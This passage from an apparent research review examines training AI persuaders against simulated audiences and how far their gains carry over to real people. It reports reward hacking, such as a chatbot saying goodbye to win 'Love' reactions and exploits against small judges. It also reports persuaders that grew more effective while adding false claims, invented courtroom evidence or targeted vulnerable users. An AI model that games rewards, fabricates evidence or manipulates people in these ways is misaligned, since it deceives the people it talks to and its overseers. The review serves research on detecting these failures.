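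A model's training score can also rise just because it has adapted to one simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports this for agents that carry out tasks for a simulated user. When the user's wording varied little, the agents earned more reward in training but got worse at the tasks. The researchers found the problem by testing the agents with a different simulated user, played by GPT-4.1, and reduced it by making the training user's wording more varied.

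Building the simulator from real reactions does not remove the risk. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicted whether users would respond to a message with a "Love" reaction. As developers optimised a chatbot for that prediction, the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye on every turn. People probably leave these reactions at the end of a pleasant conversation. If so, saying goodbye sooner would not make them happier, because the farewell accompanies their satisfaction without causing it.

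Other exploits could easily work on people, including hiding errors, leaving out risks, flattering them and inventing facts they can't check. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) offers a rare chance to compare a simulated gain with a human one while also counting false claims. El and Zou trained two models with about 8 billion parameters to write product descriptions, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters who chose between pairs of messages, and the models learned from the majority's choice. This method is simpler than most RL, but like RL against a simulated audience, it rewards messages that the audience prefers.

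In the sales task, one trained model won 55.9% of simulated comparisons with its untrained version. People chose its descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The simulation therefore did not noticeably overestimate the gain, though the human figure has a margin of error of about 3 points.

False claims explain very little of that gain. GPT-4o checked the descriptions against the original product information and found misrepresentations in 2.6% of them, up from 2.3%. Even if every additional false description had turned a certain loss into a certain win, the increase would account for only about 0.3 of the 6.2 points. The check might have missed vaguer exaggeration, such as a claim that a watch case uses "high-quality materials", so misleading language could account for more of the gain.

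The other tasks gave mixed results. Training on simulated social media users raised disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's posts but lowered it from 7.8% to 5.5% of the other's. When El and Zou described the simulated voters by age, income and similar facts instead of giving them biographies, the average rise in election disinformation disappeared, but populist language still increased. What a persuader learns can therefore depend on how researchers describe the audience, even when the same model simulates that audience.

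### How well practical checks worked

Limiting length is the simplest fix, and it can improve results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, trained models on role-played social tasks such as bargaining. Adding a length penalty cut a model's output from 1,617 to 647 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn and raised its score on the hardest tasks from 7.56 to 7.85 out of 10. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, however, a reward based on length led to new exploits.

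Testing with a different judge can also help. In that study, every exploit against the small judge was less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had not used in training. In their work on assistants, Suh and colleagues used one set of model judges for training and another for testing.

Sometimes such checks find nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues trained with one judge and tested with another, and two further judges also scored their method higher than standard GRPO. On the hardest tasks, though, its lead ranged from 0.41 points with the main test judge to 0.14 with the least capable one. Human reviewers who looked for tricks, such as announcing an agreement that the other side had never made, found no evidence of them. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) reports that its gains on similar tasks held up with five conversation partners and five judges. Reward hacking is therefore not inevitable,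 although *One Model, All Roles* (2026) still describes it as a significant problem in long conversations and in contests where one side must win.

Changing the juror did little to expose the invented evidence in court. When Wei and colleagues replaced their juror with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the relationship between persuasion and misconduct looked much the same. The auditor caught the fabrications because it had the real evidence, which adding more jurors would not have provided.

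Developers can also improve the simulator. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) proposes training simulated users to behave more like real ones, because a simulator that agrees too readily lets a model win approval without completing its task. *MIMESIS* (2026) offers some evidence for this approach. Its 9-billion-parameter simulator learned from human conversations, with further RL on 13 realistic patterns of user behaviour. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This held for all nine unfamiliar users in the test, which were language models rather than people.

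## How closely simulated audiences match real people

A more realistic simulator should help a persuader's skills carry over to people, but a simulator can be realistic in one respect and not in another. Three kinds of match matter for persuasion. A simulator matches people on effect size if a message that moves people by 5 points also moves the simulated audience by about 5. It matches on ranking if messages have the same order of persuasiveness for the simulated audience as for people. Finally, it can match people in how it reacts to the unusual messages an optimiser finds, which resemble little in the data used to build the simulator.

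An error in size does little harm if it is the same for every message. Suppose a simulator doubles every effect. The training objective then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[2r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \tfrac{\beta}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

which has the same solution as the original objective with half the KL penalty. The developer will expect too much of the persuader, but the persuader still learns to prefer the right messages.

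Errors in ranking do more damage. In the toy model of best-of-n selection, a developer gets a fraction of a perfect simulator's gain equal to the correlation between the simulator's scores and the true effects. In the example with 12 candidates, that correlation was 0.6, so the developer would get 60% of that gain.

Researchers usually measure this correlation on messages that people have already written or read. RL soon produces messages unlike these, so whether its gains hold for real people depends largely on how the simulator reacts to unusual messages. Those reactions are also the hardest to check, because researchers have to run the optimiser first and then show its messages to people. Most comparisons of simulated and real audiences skip this step.

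### The size of the reaction

In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tried to encourage greener behaviour in three groups of about 1,200 each: American adults, simulated copies based on their profiles, and invented characters. Each participant read a statement about climate change and plastic use or discussed the subject with a chatbot for up to five rounds. The real people barely changed their stance, while both simulated groups changed theirs significantly. The copies came closer to the human result than the invented characters did.

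The way listeners are simulated can greatly change how often persuasion succeeds. In *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026), DeepSeek wrote persuasive messages for several sets of simulated people. When DeepSeek also played the listeners, it succeeded 99% of the time on one existing benchmark and 20% of the time on the paper's own benchmark, whose characters have detailed personal reasons for their views. When a Qwen model played and judged those characters instead, success fell to 5%. The benchmarks also differed in their topics and in what counted as success, so the richer characters may explain only part of the gap between 99% and 20%.

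On the new benchmark, though, three persuasion methods ranked in the same order regardless of which of three models simulated the listeners. A ranking can therefore be stable even when the size of the effect is close to arbitrary. Zhuang and colleagues did not test whether the ranking holds for people.

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) found that half of the simulated results showed no effect, or the opposite effect, where the human study had found one. After excluding human effects close to zero, the researchers found that 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size, and more of these were too large than too small.

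### Ranking messages and predicting experiments

The best evidence for simulators concerns their ability to rank effects by size. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 preregistered survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to answer as different members of the public would after seeing each experiment's materials, then used the differences in its average answers between conditions to predict the effects. Across 476 effects, its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, which matched or beat human forecasters.

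The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), also found high correlations for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain the result. GPT-4 ranked the effects well but systematically overestimated their size. The correlation was lower in a second collection, of 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many interventions at once), but similar to that of pooled expert forecasts.

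Megastudies are the better guide to training because a persuader has to choose among many messages with the same aim. A high correlation is harder to achieve when the true effects are similar. In the toy model, a correlation of 0.85 means the errors are about 0.62 times as large as the spread of true effects. With the same errors but a third of the spread, the correlation drops to about 0.47. The effects of a single persuader's candidate replies may well be that similar.

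Predictions of real behaviour are less consistent. The system in Chen, Hu and Lu's *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics with 78% accuracy, but it did worse on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) compared simulated participants with real ones in vaccination trials. Some models missed the vaccination rate by up to 75 percentage points, and their predicted treatment effects varied erratically in sign and size. Models tuned on pilot data predicted individual decisions only in Sweden, where the questionnaire had asked about attitudes to vaccination. An ordinary logistic regression on the same questions improved predictions by a similar amount.

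That study also found that a model can reproduce outcomes without learning how an intervention changes them. Suppose 59% of a control group and 62% of a treated group get vaccinated. A model that predicts 60% for both is never off by more than 2 points, yet it misses the 3-point effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this argument in its title. In Kolluri, Wu and colleagues' *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), fine-tuning on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments brought the best model's predictions for unseen studies 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers. That improvement is useful, but it doesn't establish that the model is better at predicting the differences between messages, which a persuader learns from.

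*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested whether models playing a person are persuaded by the same replies as that person. It used data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. The data consisted of 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. The best, GPT-5.5, was right 59% of the time and the worst 54%, when guessing would have given 50%.

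Models and people agreed that long replies and replies with links were more persuasive. But people responded better to new content and confident language, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A persuader trained on such judgements might learn to paraphrase the listener and cite authorities. Testing it on a second model probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because the models agreed with one another considerably more than they did with people.

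The gap between a correlation of 0.85 and an accuracy of 59% is smaller than it looks. Hewitt and colleagues predicted averages over large groups, in which individual quirks cancel out. The Reddit test required predicting how one stranger reacted to one reply, which depends on mood, attention and what they had already read. Even a perfect model of the average reader would often mispredict that reaction. For training a persuader to move a broad audience, the relevant measure is how well the simulator ranks similar messages by their average effect, which lies somewhere between these two tests.

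### Simulated users are too easy to deal with

Conversations raise further problems, because a simulator's reply affects what the persuader does next. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, all handled by the same AI agent. Similarity was scored from 0 to 100, based on style, information sharing, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, task outcomes and ratings. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

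The simulators were too cooperative. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators' ratings were also too positive. GPT-5.1, for example, overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale. Rewriting one simulator's prompt to correct the observed faults made some of its habits more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

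In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulators cover the variety of real users. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. They used a language model to describe how each user behaved, sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and measured the divergence between real and simulated users. A divergence of 0 would mean that real and simulated users fell into each cluster equally often.

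Two groups of real users differed from each other by only 0.02 to 0.03, while the closest simulator differed from real users by 0.25 in coding and 0.41 in writing. The simulator that did best in writing had trained on data that overlapped with the test. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. Combining simulators with different habits worked better than using one alone, which supports training against a varied panel. But most of the simulators behaved alike, so adding more of them would not necessarily add variety.

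The human participants in the customer-service study were assigned a goal, so they couldn't change their minds about wanting a refund, which is a major limitation for studying persuasion. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoids this by using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a simulator wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified both the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding.

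The simulator was accurate for customers who eventually bought, overstating their progress by 0.09 steps, but it overstated progress by 0.40 steps for those who did not buy. Simulated non-buyers expressed resistance in 13.5% of messages, compared with 25% for real ones, and showed signs of deliberation in 40%, compared with 22%. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers seemed to be considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. Telling the simulator that customers could lose interest made the simulated customers less eager on average, but much of the added reluctance appeared in simulations of people who went on to buy.

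A persuader rewarded for apparent interest would therefore learn to pitch too often. This is a risk for per-turn rewards like the one Liu and colleagues used, which rises when the listener seems more open to a proposal. A reward based only on the final decision might pose less risk, because the simulator almost never produced a purchase that the real person hadn't made.

Some simulators push back more often than people do, and just as often when a chatbot agrees with them as when it disagrees. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined conversations in which a chatbot challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while a simulator based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each.

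Luna's objections depended on whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a false opinion, Luna objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. Its objections often attacked the view it was supposed to hold. Giving Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate of objection closer to the human rate, but it still objected to endorsements as often as to challenges.

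A persuader trained against Luna would learn to avoid factual errors, which is desirable, but it would get little practice at contradicting people without annoying them. Two Claude simulators reacted to challenges more like people did, though they pushed back much too often overall. The comparison relied on a language model judge to label the replies, and switching to a different judge nearly eliminated the difference between Luna and people. Even so, it shows why developers should measure both how common a simulator's reactions are and how they change.

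### Changes of belief during a conversation

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion more directly. GPT-5 argued with Americans about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and the participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after every message. In 84 analyzed conversations, 44 people ended only about 4 points closer to the persuader's side. The other 40 moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. The average shift was about 23 points, but almost no one shifted by that much, so a simulator could match the average while misrepresenting both groups.

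The researchers compared three simulated listeners. The first was an ordinary prompted model, and the second was the same kind of model with a map of related beliefs in its prompt. The third used a Bayesian network, which stores a probability for the claim and each related belief and updates them by explicit rules. Its language models only interpreted the persuader's messages and wrote the listener's replies.

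All three faced a deliberately bad persuader that repeated the same sentence every turn, stating that the claim was true or false. On average, this moved the ordinary simulator 7.6 points more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, the simulator's agreement stayed near 3 out of 100 with GPT-5 but rose to 92 with the repeated sentence. The network moved 6.9 points less with the repeated sentence than with GPT-5.

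The choice of simulator also changed which persuader seemed best. Against five leading models, the repeated sentence ranked second with the ordinary simulator, first with the one that had the belief map, and last with the network. If a bare assertion scored higher than a real argument, RL would train the persuader to use the assertion, probably quickly.

Moore and colleagues' comparison comes closer than the others to testing how a simulator reacts to the odd messages an optimiser might find, but they did not try the repeated sentence on people. We can safely assume that people would find it less persuasive than GPT-5 did, but the same assumption would be unreliable for subtler tactics.

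The evidence that the network is realistic is also weak. GPT-5.4 rated the network's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people's and about 65 for the ordinary simulator's. But the network was barely more accurate than the ordinary simulator at reproducing the beliefs of particular people, with average errors of 0.143 and 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network also depends on a language model to classify what each message supports, and a persuader could learn to mislead that model.

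*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for persuading people with particular personalities, reports a more favourable result. Five participants described themselves and debated a fixed persuader, and then simulated versions of them debated it. The persuader's average effect was 4.94 out of 9 with the people and 4.77 with the simulations.

The similar averages are weak evidence of how much people changed their minds, because DeepSeek-V3.2 scored both sets of conversations and the participants did not report their own change of mind. Across the 50 human conversations checked, the scores for people and their simulated versions had a correlation of 0.45. With so few conversations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.65, and the uncertainty is greater still because each person took part in several.

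In a larger and more demanding check against recorded outcomes, the same study had the simulator write the final message of real Reddit debates, and the judge model scored how persuaded the writer sounded. Between a debate that had changed someone's mind and one that had not, the successful debate scored higher 67% of the time with a personality profile and 60.5% without one. Chance would be 50%. The profiles helped, but most of the information about who would be persuaded was still missing.

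### What a fixed profile leaves out

Most role-playing audiences consist of written profiles that stay the same in every situation. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that this is a basic flaw, because one person's behaviour varies more between situations than behaviour varies between people. Someone who distrusts the authorities may ignore an official flood warning but leave at once when a neighbour comes to warn them. Mentioning the distrust in the profile suggests that this person will ignore every warning, while leaving it out suggests that they will act on all of them.

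Harry and Feng prove, under two assumptions, that adding detail to a fixed profile cannot make a simulator capture how a person's reaction differs from what is typical of similar people in the same situation. The simulator's output depends only on the profile, the situation and chance. Nothing in the input records the difference, so the language model has to guess. Harry and Feng propose first choosing which identity a situation brings out, such as parent or employee, and then having the model act accordingly.

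In their own test, the new design only partly reproduced the results of a published survey about advertisements for clinical trials. In that survey, the most effective theme depended on how much a person trusted the healthcare system. The design reproduced the general effect of trust on people's ratings, but not the change in which theme worked best. The proof matters more for a persuader that is meant to adapt to each listener than for one that sends everyone the same message. The simulator may reward the adaptive persuader for matching a stereotype, whereas with a single message, individual differences partly cancel out in the average.

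### What the choice of simulator does to a trained assistant

Researchers can test a simulator by training a model against it and seeing whether people prefer the result, rather than by comparing the simulator's replies with human ones. Suh and colleagues did this in the experiment on assistants described above, changing only the simulated user between training runs. They also tested each assistant with simulated users it had not trained with. Judge models scored those conversations, and the scores are shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

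| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another fine-tuned user, built from different conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People (share preferring it to the untrained assistant) | | 51% | 58% |

People showed no clear preference for the trained assistant over the original, even though training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that user and by about 12 points with either fine-tuned user. A developer who saw only the simulated results would have concluded that 60% of the gain held up in a realistic test. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the same judges supplied the rewards in training and the scores in the table, so the assistant could have learned to score well with them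 whichever simulated user it talked to.

Making the role-playing user more realistic helped somewhat. Opening each conversation with a real person's message raised the assistant's win rate against its untrained version from 55% to 60%, and then adding personality descriptions such as "Be Impatient" raised it to 61%. An assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 68% of the time. These win rates come from a benchmark built from real requests and scored by other models.

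This experiment is good causal evidence that the choice of simulator can determine whether RL produces anything people value. It is weaker evidence about persuasion. The participants had asked for help with blog posts, stories and personal statements, so they wanted the assistant to succeed. Someone being persuaded may want the persuader to fail, or may stop listening. The experiment also recorded which of two drafts participants chose, but did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

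In the writing experiment, a simulated user carried on the conversation and separate judges scored it. In much persuasion training, the simulated listener also does the scoring, so its mistakes about how people react distort both the persuader's practice and its reward. That could make the choice of simulator even more important than it was for the assistants. Training the simulator to copy real people's messages might also help less, because it can learn how people write without learning what changes their minds. To learn that, it needs records of what people believed before and after hearing an argument.

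## Experiments on people: changing attitudes and purchase choices

The largest test of a simulated audience on real people began with records of what people believed before and after an argument. Hackenburg and colleagues collected these records in three UK survey experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 models and 707 political issues. The experiments involved 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations.

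Each participant rated a policy on three 0–100 scales before and after talking to a model for 2 to 10 turns. One policy was that the UK should reach net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. In the two later studies, the control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral subject, such as cats or office work.

### Choosing replies with a model of human reactions

The researchers used conversations from the first study to build a simulated audience for the other two.

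1. They cut each of 56,283 conversations into partial versions: the first turn, the first two turns, and so on.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict, from each partial conversation, how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. To reduce overfitting, they also had it predict the person's next message and their ratings of the conversation.
3. In the later studies, the persuader drafted 12 or 20 candidate replies to every message from a participant.
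4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

This is best-of-n selection, not RL on the weights. Choosing the best of 12 shifts the distribution of a single reply by at most about 1.6 nats of KL divergence, so the optimisation was fairly mild. Hackenburg and colleagues think the method could do better, because every candidate followed the same prompt. If the prompt asked for a story, for example, the reward model could select the best story but not a reply that used statistics instead.

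The table shows the persuasive effect of each model, in percentage points.

| Persuader | Candidates | Without selection | With selection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
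| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

Across the two open models, selection added 2.32 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75). For the commercial models, which the paper calls frontier models although they include GPT-3.5, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Both gains were measured with real people, so they show that a reward model built from human reactions can make a persuader more effective. The paper does not compare them with the gains the reward model predicted, so it is unknown how much of the predicted improvement carries over to real people.

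The paper's abstract reports that post-training increased persuasiveness "by as much as 51%", which matches the gain for Llama-3.1-8B (8.97 versus 5.93). The same calculation gives 28% for the larger Llama and about 6% on average for the commercial models.

The 51% also depends on a weak starting model. The researchers trained the raw version of Llama on 100,000 ordinary conversations instead of using the chat model that Meta, its developer, had already released. A more polished model might have gained less.

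Hackenburg and colleagues point out that selection made this small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and they warn that people with little computing power could do the same. But a fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 12 drafts at every turn, so anyone copying the method would also need a reward model and the human data to train it.

### Why copying successful conversations did not work

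The researchers also tried imitation training, fine-tuning the open models on 9,270 of the most successful conversations from the first study. This added 0.26 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Combining imitation training with selection brought no clear gain over selection alone.

The likely reason is that one person's change of mind is very weak evidence of a conversation's quality. To find successful conversations, the researchers predicted each person's final opinion from their starting opinion and background, then kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion exceeded the prediction by the most. Many of the people in those conversations were probably just easier to persuade than expected.

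This filter is weak, as a rough calculation shows. The study's standard errors imply that individual results vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 15 pp. If the true quality of conversations has a standard deviation of 3 pp, the top quarter would beat the prediction by about 19 pp on average but would really be less than 1 pp better than the rest.

Optimising against a simulated audience has an advantage over copying past successes. A reward model can learn from the same noisy data because it uses failures as well as successes, and much of the noise averages out over tens of thousands of conversations.

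### Why the commercial models gained less

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models gained less because their developers' training makes their replies more consistent. By the selection formula, choosing among more consistent replies produces a smaller gain.

The reward model may also have been less accurate for GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. They were used only in the later studies, so the reward model was not trained on their conversations. Training a superhuman persuader could run into the same problem, because the persuader's best messages would also be unlike those in the human data.

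A limit on how far listeners can be moved is a less convincing explanation. In the final study, the two most persuasive models appeared to gain the most from selection, though the differences between models are within the margin of error. The two versions of GPT-4o are stronger evidence against it. The March 2025 version was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, so listeners could be moved further than the older version moved them. The researchers believe the two versions are the same size and differ only in the training OpenAI gave them after pretraining.

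That difference is larger than the 1.59 pp the researchers expect from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and several times the gain from selecting among the commercial models' replies. OpenAI has not disclosed what the new training involved, so it is unclear whether RL was responsible. The result does show that changing a model's training can increase persuasion much more than selecting among its replies did.

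### More facts, and more false ones

According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the reward model mainly favoured information. They used GPT-4o to count the factual claims in each conversation, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. They also randomly assigned persuaders one of eight prompts, and the number of claims varied widely between prompts.

The prompt that asked for facts and evidence was the most persuasive. It moved people by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on well-known techniques did worse than this basic prompt, by 1.5 points for deep canvassing (asking about the listener's views before arguing) and 0.8 points for appealing to the listener's moral values. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point larger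 persuasive effect.

The next table shows how selection and imitation changed the conversations. The "felt informative" column gives the change in agreement, on a 0–100 scale, with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot".

| Method | Claims per conversation | Felt informative | Share of claims that were accurate | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, open models | +1.15 | +3.3 | −2.2 pp | +2.32 pp |
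| Selection, commercial models, final study | +0.32 | +0.8 | −0.3 pp | +0.80 pp |
| Imitation, open models | +0.42 | +1.2 | +4.9 pp | +0.26 pp |

Selection made the open models use more factual claims, but the extra claims explain only a small part of the gain. At 0.30 pp per claim, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 pp, or 15% of the 2.32 pp gain.

How much people felt they had learned accounts for more of the gain. Across prompts, each extra point on that scale went with about 0.40 pp of persuasion, so a rise of 3.3 points would correspond to 1.3 pp, more than half the gain. The reward model may therefore have selected for facts that were newer or more relevant to the listener, as well as for more facts. But people rated the conversation after it ended, so some may have felt they had learned a lot because it had changed their mind.

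Neither calculation establishes cause and effect, because the researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and the information prompt also told the model to address misconceptions and build a logical case.

Training against some simulated audiences would not teach a persuader to prefer new information, as the simulated posters in Chen, Chen and Li's Reddit test showed. But a reward model trained on human reactions can steer a persuader towards new content instead of paraphrase.

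These gains came with some loss of accuracy. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, and its ratings of messages correlated at 0.84 with the fact-checkers' ratings. Selection lowered the accurate share by 2.2 pp for the open models and had no clear effect on the commercial ones. Other changes reduced accuracy much more. The prompt asking for facts cut the accurate share from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and that version's claims were accurate 12.5 pp less often than the older version's.

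The false claims may be a by-product of using more facts, not the reason people changed their minds. In one condition, the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make up evidence whenever that would help. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

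That seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' courtroom simulation, where invented evidence was strongly associated with success. But the model told to deceive invented only slightly more than before, so the experiment was a weak test of how well fabrication works on people. A persuader trained by RL might learn to invent much more evidence and make it much better.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt, selection method and personalisation. They predicted which conditions would be most persuasive and then checked the results in 500 conversations. The average effect was 15.9 percentage points, rising to 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate.

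### Personalisation added little

Access to personal information made the persuaders only slightly more effective. The researchers tried adding participants' opinions and reasons to the prompt, fine-tuning on personalised conversations, and giving the reward model a profile that included age, education and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 pp to a baseline of 8.5 pp. The gain was about 0.9 pp when the reward model used profiles to choose among an open model's replies. For the commercial models, the gain from a personalised reward model was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

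This suggests that people mostly agree about which replies are persuasive. If so, a developer may only need to simulate the average listener well, which is easier than predicting how individuals differ.

Personalisation could have a large effect on a few people even if the average gain is small. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target a vulnerable 2% of simulated users. If personalisation moved 2% of real participants by an extra 10 pp and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by 0.2 pp.

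### Training on the choices of 20 characters

El and Zou updated their persuader's weights using a simulated audience built without human reactions. GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. The characters voted on sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products, and El and Zou trained the persuader on the winning pitches. In the version shown below, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments.

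The researchers repeated this with 1,024 election candidates and 1,024 news articles, then tested the models on new material. A second language model checked their output for problems and counted any figure missing from the source as disinformation. The first column of results shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version with the simulated audience.

| Task and model | Comparisons won | Problems found, before and after training |
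|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7%, 7.2%. Populist language: 26.7%, 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1%, 6.4%. Populist language: 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7%, 4.8%. Unsafe encouragement: 1.6%, 1.9% |
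| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8%, 5.5%. Unsafe encouragement: 1.0%, 1.4% |

Problems became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, although the prompts included instructions to stay faithful to the source. Most increases were small. The largest increase, in Qwen's social media posts, is the "188.6% more disinformation" in the paper's abstract.

The abstract also links a 6.3% increase in sales to a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from differently trained versions of Llama. The 14.0% figure is for the version in the table. El and Zou ran the checker three times, and in two runs the misrepresentation rate was 2.54% both before and after training, so the entire rise comes from the third. The evidence that training made this model's sales pitches more deceptive is therefore very weak, and this is the only model El and Zou tested on people.

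Performance also depended heavily on how the researchers described the simulated audience. Training on the 20 characters barely improved Qwen's sales performance, but its win rate rose to 57.8% when El and Zou gave the simulated customers demographic profiles instead.

In the human test, 38 people chose which of two descriptions of the same product would make them more likely to buy it. Across 49 products, they preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices. They didn't buy anything, so the result doesn't show how many extra sales the training would produce.

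The 56.2% result with people is encouragingly close to the 55.9% in simulation, but it is less precise than it looks. El and Zou treated the 925 choices as independent, although about 19 people judged each pair of pitches. If one pitch is clearly better, most of them will choose it, so their answers will add less information than judgments of 19 different pairs would. A correlation of just 0.1 between choices about the same product would increase the margin of error from about 3 to more than 5 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.2, the result would no longer be statistically significant.

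Even if the simulated gain transferred in full, gains from harder training might not transfer as well. Each training example was the better-liked of two pitches, and choosing the best of two shifts a model by at most about 0.2 nats of KL divergence, so overoptimisation is unlikely. The result therefore supports using simulated audiences to make modest improvements to short sales texts, but it doesn't show what happens when RL optimises a persuader much more strongly.

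### When imitation worked and preference training did not

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reported nearly the opposite of Hackenburg and colleagues' results. The experiment assigned 835 American adults to five groups. They read short texts on ten political issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico, and rated their agreement before and after each text.

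Three groups read texts from successive versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

1. The researchers first trained the model on pages from conspiracy websites, because it had still refused some requests for persuasive text.
2. They next trained it to imitate arguments from a dataset published by Anthropic, in which people had rated claims before and after reading an argument.
3. Finally, they paired arguments for the same claim and trained the model to prefer the one followed by the larger change in rating. They used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of the algorithm that Arnesen and colleagues used to train debaters.

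Imitation increased the average change in attitude from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, or by 0.30 standard deviations. IPO raised it to 0.185, a further increase of 0.03 standard deviations that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The imitation result may differ from the earlier one because Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that could already hold a persuasive conversation, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues started with one they had just trained on conspiracy pages. Imitation may have taught that model the basic skill of arguing for a claim.

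The table compares the attempts to go beyond imitation.

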